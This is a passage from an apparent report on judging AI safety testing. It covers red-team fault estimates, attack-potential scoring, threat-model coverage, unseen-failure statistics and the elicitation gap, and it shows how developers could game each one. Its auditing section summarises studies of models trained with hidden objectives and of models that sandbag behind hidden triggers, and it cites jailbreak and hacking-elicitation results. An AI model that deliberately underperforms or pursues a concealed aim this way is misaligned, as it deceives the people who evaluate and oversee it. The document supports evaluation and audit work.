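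A developer can make the estimate look better by sharing hints between teams. Suppose a manager tells the second team which areas the first team found interesting. The second team looks there and, with limited time, finds four more of the first team's faults instead of four new ones. The teams still report 20 and 15 faults, but the overlap rises from 10 to 14. The estimated total falls to 300 / 14, or about 21, and the teams know of 21 faults, so almost none seem to be missing. If the model has 30 faults, nine are still unknown, compared with five without the hint.

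The overlap can also be too high without any cheating, because teams with the same training and tools tend to find the same easy faults. If the developer instead gives each team a different area to test, the teams will have few faults in common and the formula will give a total that is far too high. Somebody also has to decide whether two jailbreaks with different wording are the same fault. A developer that freely merges similar findings will increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

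To prevent most of this, each team could file a dated list with an outsider before the teams talk, and the outsider could do the matching. An auditor should also read the instructions that each team received. But the method gives no estimate when both teams find nothing, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

### Scoring the attacker

The computer security industry has a way of grading expertise together with the other things an attacker needs. Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Its evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), rates the "attack potential" that a successful attack requires by adding up points for five factors:

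| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets that only a few insiders know |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for difficult access |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

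A total below 10 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as beyond High. A product passes at the strictest level only if every successful attack on it scores at least 25 points.

This scale treats headcount very differently than a system card does. One proficient person scores 3 points for expertise, and so does a group of proficient people. An expert scores 6. A team scores the full 8 only if it has experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of hardware, and the attack needs expertise in each. Adding 200 more people with the same background therefore does not change the expertise score.

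The scale also gives no points for time when an attack takes seven hours, which is how long AISI's expert needed to jailbreak the stronger of the two models AISI compared. If an expert took that long using only public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, the attack would score 6 points, all for expertise. A product with such a weakness would fail at every level of the standard. That may be too harsh for AI models, since Common Criteria says the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

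AI developers could exploit the points for inside knowledge. They sometimes give testers confidential documents to save time. If the expert in the example had seen a sensitive description of the safeguards, the developer could argue that the attack required it and add 7 points, raising the total to 13, or Enhanced-Basic. With a document that only a few employees had read, the total would rise to 17, or Moderate. An auditor can check that claim by asking somebody who hasn't seen the document to repeat the attack.

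A single score also combines the work of discovering an attack with the work of repeating it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, compares the general table with a smartcard version that scores the two stages separately. In the smartcard version, more than four months of work earns up to 6 points if it was spent finding the attack, but up to 10 if every repetition takes that long. Scoring the stages separately would suit jailbreaks, which can take hours to discover and minutes to copy. GlobalPlatform also notes that the method doesn't really consider attacks with multiple parts.

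### What certificates have missed

When Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002, the security researcher Jonathan Shapiro complained of "grade inflation". In a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), he wrote that the standard's community modestly exaggerated what each level meant because it feared people would see real assurance as impossibly difficult.

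A more serious problem is that the company selling the product selects and pays the laboratory. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, argue that this rewards laboratories for asking fewer questions. Governments license the laboratories and can revoke the licences, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no government that had done so. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

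One of the resulting failures involved the card terminals used in British shops. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, cite a requirement that tampering with a terminal should cost at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues showed that a criminal could cut a small hole in one popular terminal and read customers' PINs with a paperclip. Its makers advertised a Common Criteria evaluation, but the evaluation was done outside the official scheme, which would have required a public report. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal for the banks, but no government body had checked the work, and the researchers couldn't learn the laboratory's name.

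Official certificates could mislead too, because even highly qualified evaluators won't find flaws in parts they aren't asked to examine. An IBM security module achieved the highest level under a related American standard, but the certificate didn't cover the banking software that ran on it. Researchers used a flaw in this software to extract the secret keys without touching the hardware.

Anderson and Fuloria also describe how the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland chose a licensed laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate its security plans. A licence, like a PhD, shows past competence in some field, which may not be the expertise an evaluation needs.

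None of these critics thinks that buyers can judge security for themselves. Certificates exist because the seller knows more than the buyer. Under an earlier American scheme, government engineers examined products and, at the scheme's higher levels, tried hard to break into them. This gave reasonable assurance but often took two to three years, so certified products were always out of date. An AI developer that releases several models a year could not wait that long.

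### Blind tests of skill

A developer or regulator could give testers a model with a known fault and see whether they find it, instead of checking their qualifications. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have the secret aim of doing whatever it believed the programs that score answers during training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim or how the researchers had instilled it.

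Three of the teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. One failure isn't enough to tell whether access or skill made the difference, but access is a plausible explanation because the training data contained clues to the aim. A system card that gave only the teams' sizes and qualifications would have left out the difference in access.

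Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models did worse on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, and the other three were harmless. Some had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

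The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was confident that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release. In the second phase the team got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer, which made its scores jump. The team also cleared one harmless model, but it misclassified the other sandbagger, which it had classified correctly in the first phase, so it ended with two out of five.

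The blue team were specialists from organisations that study this problem, so their credentials would have looked impressive in a system card. But the game was deliberately difficult. The red team could train the models to deceive, which is probably harder to detect than accidental sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also point out that they can't estimate how often testers would succeed from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from an earlier trial.

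The small number of models is a general weakness of such games. Someone who flips a coin for each of five models has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right. With 20 models, the chance of getting at least 15 right by guessing is only about 2 percent, but examining 20 models at the blue team's pace would take 960 person-hours. The test also has to include harmless models, because otherwise a tester could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous.

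Credentials are still useful, since people with more relevant expertise found more problems in the banking study. But Nielsen and Landauer also cite an earlier result in which the numbers of problems the same evaluators found in two studies had a correlation of 0.57. Some people are consistently better at finding faults than others with similar qualifications, and a blind test can identify them. It would be sensible to invite testers based on their credentials and weight their findings by how well they do on blind tests.

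A developer could game blind tests too, by planting obvious faults or letting testers practise on the same kind of fault beforehand. For the results to be convincing, an outsider should prepare the models and keep the answers secret. The planted faults should also be as hard to find as the real ones people worry about, which is difficult to judge when nobody has found the real ones yet.

### Crowds, famous names and friendly testers

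The easiest way to increase headcount is to invite the public. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge had either 339 testers or 13,960, depending on whether the count includes people who passed no questions. By Nielsen and Landauer's formula, a thousand people who each have a 0.1 percent chance of finding the average fault will find about 63 percent of the faults, slightly fewer than the 65 percent or so that ten people with a 10 percent chance each will find. A crowd can be useful, particularly if its members think differently. But a developer that reports the size of a crowd should also report how many of its members found anything, or how many could find a planted fault.

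A system card might list a prize-winning biologist as an expert tester even if they only joined one video call and tried a few prompts. Readers can't tell from the biologist's reputation how much of the model they saw. Developers could reveal this by stating what each named expert tested and for how long, especially if they let the experts correct the description before publication.

Developers can also hire excellent people and give them unimportant work. Anderson and Fuloria describe American standards for high-security locks, which specified how long a lock should resist picking but ignored bumping, a quick way to open many locks with a specially cut key and a soft hammer. They say that the lock makers had in effect written the standards. An AI developer could similarly ask a leading hacker to test only the attacks it has already fixed. An auditor can check for this by comparing the hacker's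 instructions with what the hacker says they would have liked to test. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks. Such instructions make it harder to limit experts to unimportant work.

Financial dependence is harder to detect than a narrow assignment, because an independent tester and a friendly one can hand in identical reports. Early access to new models may also give testers an advantage in research or business, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. Even evaluators who work inside a developer's offices may depend on the developer to let them stay.

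Disclosing payments and past contracts would help readers judge this, but it wouldn't change the incentive. A regulator could go further by choosing the testers itself, from a pool of people who have done well in blind tests, and charging the developer a fixed fee. A tester who found many faults would then have a better chance of getting the next job.

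## Measuring coverage of threat models

A coverage percentage should show how many routes to harm the testers left out, but it can depend as much on how someone writes the list of routes as on what the testers do.

### Building a coverage figure

To calculate coverage, a developer lists the harms a model might contribute to and, for each harm, who might cause it and what steps they would take. The developer then matches its tests to those steps and counts how many steps have at least one test.

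Suppose a company is about to release an AI office assistant, and one harm on its list is invoice fraud, in which a business pays a bill it doesn't owe. An outsider might pose as a supplier, or a dishonest employee might commit the fraud from inside. The last column is the company's guess at how much each step contributes to the risk, out of 100 points:

| Actor | Step | Tested? | Risk points |
|---|---|---|---|
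| Outsider | Find out who supplies the business | Yes | 5 |
| Outsider | Copy the supplier's invoice | Yes | 5 |
| Outsider | Email the accountant new bank details | Yes | 10 |
| Outsider | Convince the accountant by phone | No | 30 |
| Outsider | Move the money on | No | 10 |
| Employee | Register a fake supplier | Yes | 10 |
| Employee | Keep each payment below the approval limit | No | 15 |
| Employee | Alter the records | No | 15 |

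Four of the eight steps have a test, so coverage is 50 percent. The same four tests can also produce very different figures:

| Way of counting | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 4 of 8 steps | 50% |
| Merge the email and the phone call into "persuade the accountant" | 4 of 7 steps | 57% |
| Split the copied invoice into layout, logo and payment terms | 6 of 10 steps | 60% |
| Leave out the dishonest employee | 3 of 5 steps | 60% |
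| Merge, split and leave out | 5 of 6 steps | 83% |
| Weight the original steps by risk | 30 of 100 points | 30% |

The weighted figure comes from

coverage = Σ w<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of step i, and t<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the step has a test and 0 if it doesn't. If the weights are right, 30 percent describes the testing better than 50 percent does. But a company that wanted a higher figure could decide that accountants rarely phone suppliers.

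These figures are the same whether the company tested a step with one prompt or a hundred long runs, and regardless of what it found. Testing every step also isn't always the best plan. If the fraud can't succeed without the phone call, strong evidence that the assistant is no help with the call may be worth more than quick tests of all eight steps, although a scammer could still make the call himself.

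The choice of unit also affects real coverage figures. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched benchmark questions to four risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. About 88 percent of the questions fell under harmful manipulation, almost entirely because the researchers put questions about bias and hallucination (made-up answers) in that category. Only 1.7 percent concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 0.8 percent cyber attacks, and 0.4 percent loss of control.

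These figures are shares of questions, which makes them easy to misread. Deleting half of the manipulation questions would raise the share for weapons from 1.7 to about 3 percent without adding any questions. The 3,396 weapons questions might be enough, or they might repeatedly test the same few facts. The clearest finding is that no question tested whether a model could do AI research, which the researchers had counted as part of loss of control.

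*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses the same four risks but limits how many questions each benchmark can contribute and removes near-duplicates, which left 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks. The limits stop one huge benchmark from dominating, but the team still used its own judgment to decide which benchmarks gave the clearest evidence for each risk.

### The assumptions behind a clean result

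Anyone who relies on a coverage figure assumes that the list is complete and that each test is a fair proxy for its step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and defend such assumptions. They write that evaluators of an existing model usually work out how it could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, try to get the model to do them, and trigger a response, such as holding back the release, if it succeeds. If it fails, the developer concludes that the model is probably safe.

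This conclusion requires the evaluators to have thought of every relevant threat. The company's list doesn't include a scammer using the office assistant to break into the supplier's real email account, so the company would be wrong if the assistant could do that. The conclusion also requires that a model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous one too. A test of whether the assistant can imitate a supplier's writing style would be a poor proxy, because a scammer could resend a genuine old email with one number changed. Finally, the evaluators must have elicited the model's full ability.

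Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because evaluators only need to anticipate what malicious people could come up with, though even that is hard if those people work for a government. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, since it may notice ways to cause harm that humans don't. Predictions about future models need seven other assumptions, including that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them.

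Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions and the reasons for them, except where this would give attackers ideas, and that outside experts review them. Development of high-risk systems would stop if the reasons weren't good enough. They say that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so a regulator that applied this rule strictly might have to halt development whatever the tests showed.

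People who find that too burdensome can still accept the case for disclosure. If the company states that it assumed accountants never phone suppliers, an accountant can challenge that assumption, which they couldn't do if the company reported only "50 percent coverage".

Some later evaluations disclose such assumptions, though the paper may not have influenced them. METR did so in a caveat about its o3 scores, and *Bench-2-CoP* describes how it matched capabilities to risks. But most of the documents McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit, which is one of the easiest elicitation assumptions to state.

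The demand for justification has had less effect on practice, though researchers keep returning to it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which providers must support their claims with evidence, rely on them only as far as the evidence allows, and let others challenge them. It warns that completing a documentation checklist is not enough. A developer could easily paste "we considered all relevant threats" into every system card.

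### Code coverage as a target

Software engineers have used coverage as a target for much longer. Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during its tests, measured in lines, branches or more complicated units. A test has to run a faulty line to detect the fault, but it may still miss it.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examines how well coverage predicts whether a set of tests will find faults. The researchers took five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines and randomly drew sets of tests from those the programs' developers had written. For each program they made 1,000 sets of each size, starting with 3 tests, then 10, and so on up to 3,000 where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 sets. They then used a tool to create faulty versions of the programs, called mutants, through small changes such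 as reversing a condition, and counted how many mutants each set caught.

Across sets of different sizes, the rank correlation between the share of statements a set ran and the share of mutants it caught was between 0.81 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that coverage ranked the sets perfectly. But larger sets tend to run more code and also catch more mutants, and among sets of equal size the correlation was always lower. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a program that handles Microsoft documents, and from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, which handles dates.

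In HSQLDB, a database program, test sets with higher coverage caught a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran, with a correlation of −0.35. Padded tests would probably produce the same pattern, although nobody here was trying to pad.

Stricter forms of coverage hardly changed the results. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can point to neglected parts of a program, but that coverage should not be a quality target. A weakness of the study is that they treated a mutant as harmless if the program's full set of tests missed it, which excluded 35 percent of the mutants for Apache POI.

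Rahul Gopinath and colleagues disagreed in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference. They compared test sets across many projects and found that statement coverage best predicted how many mutants a set caught. They argued that developers usually have one set of tests to judge and rarely compare many sets for the same program.

Gopinath and Holmes later tried to resolve the contradiction in a paper they co-wrote, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. In it, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that comparing random test sets of equal size is misleading, because developers don't aim for a certain number of tests and can merge or split tests without changing what gets checked. Coverage and size also rise together so closely that a correlation can't show which of them explains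 the faults detected.

In a different comparison on 231 real faults, Chen and colleagues found that tests chosen because they added coverage were more likely to catch a fault than the same number chosen at random. But when the researchers cut down test sets that caught a fault, while keeping coverage complete, the sets became substantially less likely to catch it. Coverage seems to be a good way to choose the next test but a poor way to decide which tests are unnecessary. An AI developer could similarly delete most of its tests for each threat and still report 100 percent coverage.

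More recent work suggests that the usefulness of coverage depends on what the tests are for. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code. When the models worked from correct code, to guard against later mistakes, coverage was a useful way to compare the models' tests, even after the researchers accounted for the number of tests. Coverage was not reliable when the code might already contain the fault. Safety testers are usually in the second situation, since they look for faults in a model that already exists.

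Coverage can also stop distinguishing good tests from bad ones when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that AI-written tests ran close to 100 percent of the lines of code, but the share of mutants (deliberately introduced bugs) they caught varied, and its correlation with line coverage was only 0.11. If a law required high threat coverage, AI developers might all reach nearly 100 percent too.

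### Counting attackers' techniques

Unlike the lines of a program, attackers' methods can't all be counted, so computer security companies measure coverage against a list, much as AI testers do. The usual list is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques from real attacks, published by the American non-profit MITRE. Companies that sell detection software advertise how many of the techniques their products cover.

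Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the detection rules of three commercial products in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* The products covered 48 to 55 percent of the 191 ATT&CK techniques. Without the rules for low and medium risks, coverage fell to 25 or 26 percent. About a tenth of all techniques had only one rule in a given product, while one product had 142 rules for a single technique.

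All of the products left out the same 53 techniques, often for good reasons. Some rules would set off too many false alarms, and some techniques take place outside the customer's computers, for example on social media. A vendor aiming for 100 percent coverage would have to write unusable rules. Vendors also labelled rules inconsistently, so two products could detect the same malware and get credit for different techniques.

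Part of the problem is that a technique is too large a unit. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that detection of the same technique differed greatly between evaluations, because attackers can carry it out in completely different ways. MITRE has since developed a smaller unit that distinguishes these variants. In an example from *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), an attacker can schedule a task on a Windows computer from the command line, through the PowerShell scripting tool, or by editing the system's registry. If a technique has eight known variants and a company's rules detect two, MITRE reports 2/8 instead of marking the technique as covered. It also rates how hard each rule is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity.

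AI testers could report threat coverage in the same way. In the invoice example, if the company knew six ways to send the accountant new bank details and had tested one, it would report 1/6 for that step. This would make it harder to gain credit by merging steps, although the company could still leave variants out of its list.

High overall coverage can also hide weak spots. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that ATT&CK offers detection guidance for 294 of the 333 techniques used against healthcare organisations (88.3 percent). But it lists an average of 5.0 data sources for detecting each technique used to carry data out of a network, and only 0.67 for each one used to study a target beforehand. The early techniques leave fewer traces. AI evaluations may have a similar bias towards steps that are easy to test.

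### Estimating what testers haven't seen

Coverage percentages can't include failures that nobody thought to list. Testers can estimate how likely such failures are from the ones they have already found. Suppose they run 1,000 tests and sort the failures into types, and 20 of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new type is

U = f<sub>1</sub> / n = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

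Here f<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen exactly once, and n is the number of tests, including those without a failure. This works because, if the 1,000 tests were in random order, the last one would reveal a new type only if it was one of the 20 tests whose type appeared nowhere else.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and ecologists use it to estimate their chance of finding a new species. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to make it crash. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted the different paths that the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it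 was about 0.8 in a million.

No input had crashed the library. If testers count only failures and find none, the formula puts the chance of a failure at zero, which is far too optimistic. Böhme avoided this by counting every type of behaviour. A crash would have been a new type, so the chance that the next input would cause one was at most about the chance that it would reveal any new type. AI testers could likewise count types of behaviour in their transcripts instead of failures alone, though they would have to agree on what makes two transcripts different.

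Ecologists also estimate the number of types still missing, using f<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / 2f<sub>2</sub>, where f<sub>2</sub> is the number of types seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, which implied about 1,430 missing paths and a total of almost 6,400. After a week, Böhme's estimate of the total was 5,408, and the fuzzer had found all but 16 of them. The early estimate was nearly a fifth higher than the later one, but the fuzzer did find about 450 more paths after the first 12 hours. All these estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate.

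Tests of AI systems should resemble real use. Another difficulty is that a developer might check the estimated chance of a new type of failure every day and stop testing as soon as it happens to look low. To address this, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on that chance that remains valid whenever the developer stops. They tried it on records of people working with coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10 percent.

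A developer might accept a 10 percent chance of a new coding mistake but not a 10 percent chance of a new catastrophe. Automated checking didn't solve the problem of cost either. With a cheap, imperfect labeller, one version of the method needed only 896 carefully checked labels, but it also needed 8,943 sessions.

A developer can also lower the Good–Turing estimate by adding easy tests. Suppose the developer whose 1,000 tests gave an estimate of 2 percent adds 9,000 easy tests, such as requests to correct spelling, and they reveal no failures. The 20 failure types still appear once each, so the estimate falls to 20 / 10,000, or 0.2 percent. The estimated chance of seeing a new type of failure is now ten times lower, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the difficult tasks.

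An auditor could catch this by checking whether the 20 types reappear. If each occurs about once in 1,000 ordinary tests, it should appear about nine more times in another 9,000. If none reappears, the new tests probably differ from the old ones. The auditor can then calculate the estimate separately for each group of tests and weight the results by each group's share of real use. If spelling corrections make up 30 percent of what users ask for, and the original tests represent the rest, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0%, or 1.4 percent. Li and colleagues include a correction of this kind, but it works only if the testers know how the tests differ from real use.

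A developer can also lower the estimate by defining types more broadly. If it merges the 20 single failures into four types with five failures each, f<sub>1</sub> drops to zero. Repeating a scenario can have the same effect, because a failure that occurs in two runs no longer counts as a type seen once. An auditor should see how the developer grouped the failures and ask somebody else to regroup a sample of them.

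Even when calculated honestly, the Good–Turing estimate mostly describes ordinary users. A scammer looks for a request that works rather than sending random ones, and may then repeat it a thousand times. The estimate therefore suits accidents better than attacks, and testers still need threat models for attacks.

### Who should write the list

If a regulator or industry body published one fixed list of threat models, readers could compare developers directly, and no company could leave out a threat such as a dishonest employee. But developers would know what was on the list, so a company could train its model to refuse the listed requests without addressing slightly different ones. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes a related problem in security software. Some techniques in MITRE's public tests, such as opening a command-line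 shell, can be harmless. A product that raised an alarm every time would do well on that item but give its users too many false alarms.

People also disagree about which risks belong on a public list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the European code should focus on extreme risks, which arose during its negotiation, and observes that the code's four specified risks barely address fundamental rights.

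A developer's own list of threat models can fit the model better. An agent that can change files on a company's servers needs different threat models from a chatbot that answers questions about recipes, and the developer is the first to know which tools a new model will have. But the developer can draw the list narrowly. The three areas in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* don't include manipulation, which is one of the four risks in the European code. OpenAI could report 100 percent coverage of its own areas without testing for manipulation.

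Developers can use both kinds of list, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the European code requires this, but they should report coverage of each separately. Suppose a developer has tested 10 of the 20 items on a public list. If it adds 30 easy items of its own and tests them all, its combined coverage rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though ten items on the public list are still untested.

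An auditor should also confirm that the tests took place. *Silent Success* (2026) examines nine cases in which people drew stronger conclusions than their evidence supported, including a software release approved on the basis of checks that never ran. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have revealed the mistake.

An auditor could check whether a developer has drawn its list of threat models too narrowly by asking outside specialists to write their own lists before seeing the developer's. If the specialists identify 25 routes to harm and the developer has tested 15 of them, its coverage of the specialists' list is 60 percent, regardless of the figure it calculated from its own list. The developer can then test the other ten or explain why they don't matter.

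## Estimating the elicitation gap

Testers can cover every threat on a list and still underestimate the model's abilities on each one, because a model may fail a test that it could pass with better prompting. The elicitation gap measures how much ability the testers missed. It would be the most informative of the proposed measures if anyone could calculate it exactly.

### A subtraction with an unknown term

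For a given model and test, the gap is

G = S* − S

Here S is the score the testers measured, and S* is the best score the model could reach with any available elicitation. If S is 43 and S* is 60, the gap is 17 points.

Nobody observes S*, because testers can try only a few of the possible combinations of prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. Their best result is a lower bound on S*, so a poor result doesn't show that S* is low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that there is no principled method for determining whether testers have found the best elicitation, and that more thorough testing of the current kind won't solve this.

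In practice, a developer measures a default score S<sub>0</sub>, tries to improve on it and ends up with S<sub>1</sub>. The distance from the default to the best achievable score is then

S* − S<sub>0</sub> = (S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>) + (S* − S<sub>1</sub>)

The developer can report S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>, the improvement it found, but readers would rather know S* − S<sub>1</sub>, the ability nobody has elicited yet. Any published gap is therefore a lower bound on the full gap, unless someone has estimated S* by extrapolation.

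Luck can make even the lower bound too high. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the prompt. A tester tries 20 prompts on 100 questions each and keeps the best result. That result will average about 49 percent, so the tester will report a gap of 9 points that doesn't exist. To avoid this, METR founder Beth Barnes told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 interview, testers should develop their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure the improvement on another. AISI's guide for its own researchers, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, also calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study and a record of failed attempts.

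Testers also have to decide what counts as elicitation, since a prompt can supply the ability it is supposed to reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) consider it fair to test whether a model can translate French words by asking it to imitate a professional translator, but not by pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they admit that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

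### Achievable by whom

S* also depends on who does the elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would do. It concedes that further improvement is always possible, so testers have no clear stopping point.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call the absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They propose asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A fraudster with $500 and a weekend would then have a different S* from an intelligence agency with a year, and testers might be able to estimate the fraudster's.

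The elicitation gap is harder for testers to estimate when the user is a government agency. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government could combine a model with restricted assets, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws. Testers without those assets can't find out how much they add, so the developer's score would be the same whether the gain was large or negligible.

For ordinary criminals, the gap depends on whether the testers are better at elicitation than the criminals they stand in for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The team can't match everyone who tinkers with AI models, but it can read what they publish, as the terrorists can. Redwood Research treats abilities that the model might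 withhold as a separate and harder problem, because being better at elicitation than human attackers doesn't show what the model would do when nobody is testing it.

### Default against improved elicitation

The most direct way to estimate the elicitation gap is to test a model as it comes, improve the set-up and test it again. METR (2024) did this with versions of GPT-4. It assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and answering hard science questions, and did not use them to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

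| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 with a basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| OpenAI's June 2023 version with the same basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 version with METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

The raw model had learned only to predict text. OpenAI's later training, which taught it to follow instructions, raised its score about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score by 8 points, which could have been chance. METR tentatively concluded that improving an agent dramatically isn't easy once the developer has trained the model well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

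The gap was 33 points or 8, depending on which version counts as the default. METR had reasons to think these figures could be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have lowered the starting score and exaggerated the gap. It had also left out some groups of tasks that a similar agent never managed, which may have made the differences between agents look larger. But METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it skipped some obvious techniques, so the gap may have been larger than it measured. METR's guide to testing autonomous models presents the study as a basis for "very approximate" estimates.

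Poor elicitation can also lower a score. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, although all three used the same model. A developer that tried only those two would have found no gain and might have concluded that the default score was the best the model could do.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because an 8-point gain on GPT-4 is weak evidence of how much a 2026 model could still gain from better elicitation. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas the models in AISI's recent hacking tests were still improving at 50 million.

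### What an outside team gets from the same model

A developer that judges its own elicitation may stop too early, so it is useful to compare its results with another team's. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that Anthropic got 0.21 from its model Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, an increase one-tenth the size of the gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6.

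Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, and thinks there may have been a good reason but the company should have explained it. Without an explanation, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the 0.30 is an elicitation gap.

Scoring rules can produce a difference just as large. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If an outside team had reported the higher score, it would have looked like much better elicitation. Whether the extra attempts belong in S* depends on the threat. They belong there for hacking, where an attacker can often try again, but not for deceiving a bank clerk when there is only one chance. Readers need to know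 that both teams used the same model version, tasks, number of attempts and token budget before subtracting one team's score from the other's.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that testers sometimes get very different results, but not how often.

Agreement between two teams is weak evidence that the elicitation gap is small. The outside team may have had only a week of access and no permission to fine-tune. Both teams may also have used the same public scaffold and missed the same ability.

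### What later users achieved

Once a model is public, thousands of people try to get more out of it, and a few publish their results. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one type of memory flaw in CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that the model then exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several. The elicitation gap in the original result was therefore at least 95 percentage points. The new scaffold accounted for 66 of these and the extra attempts for 29.

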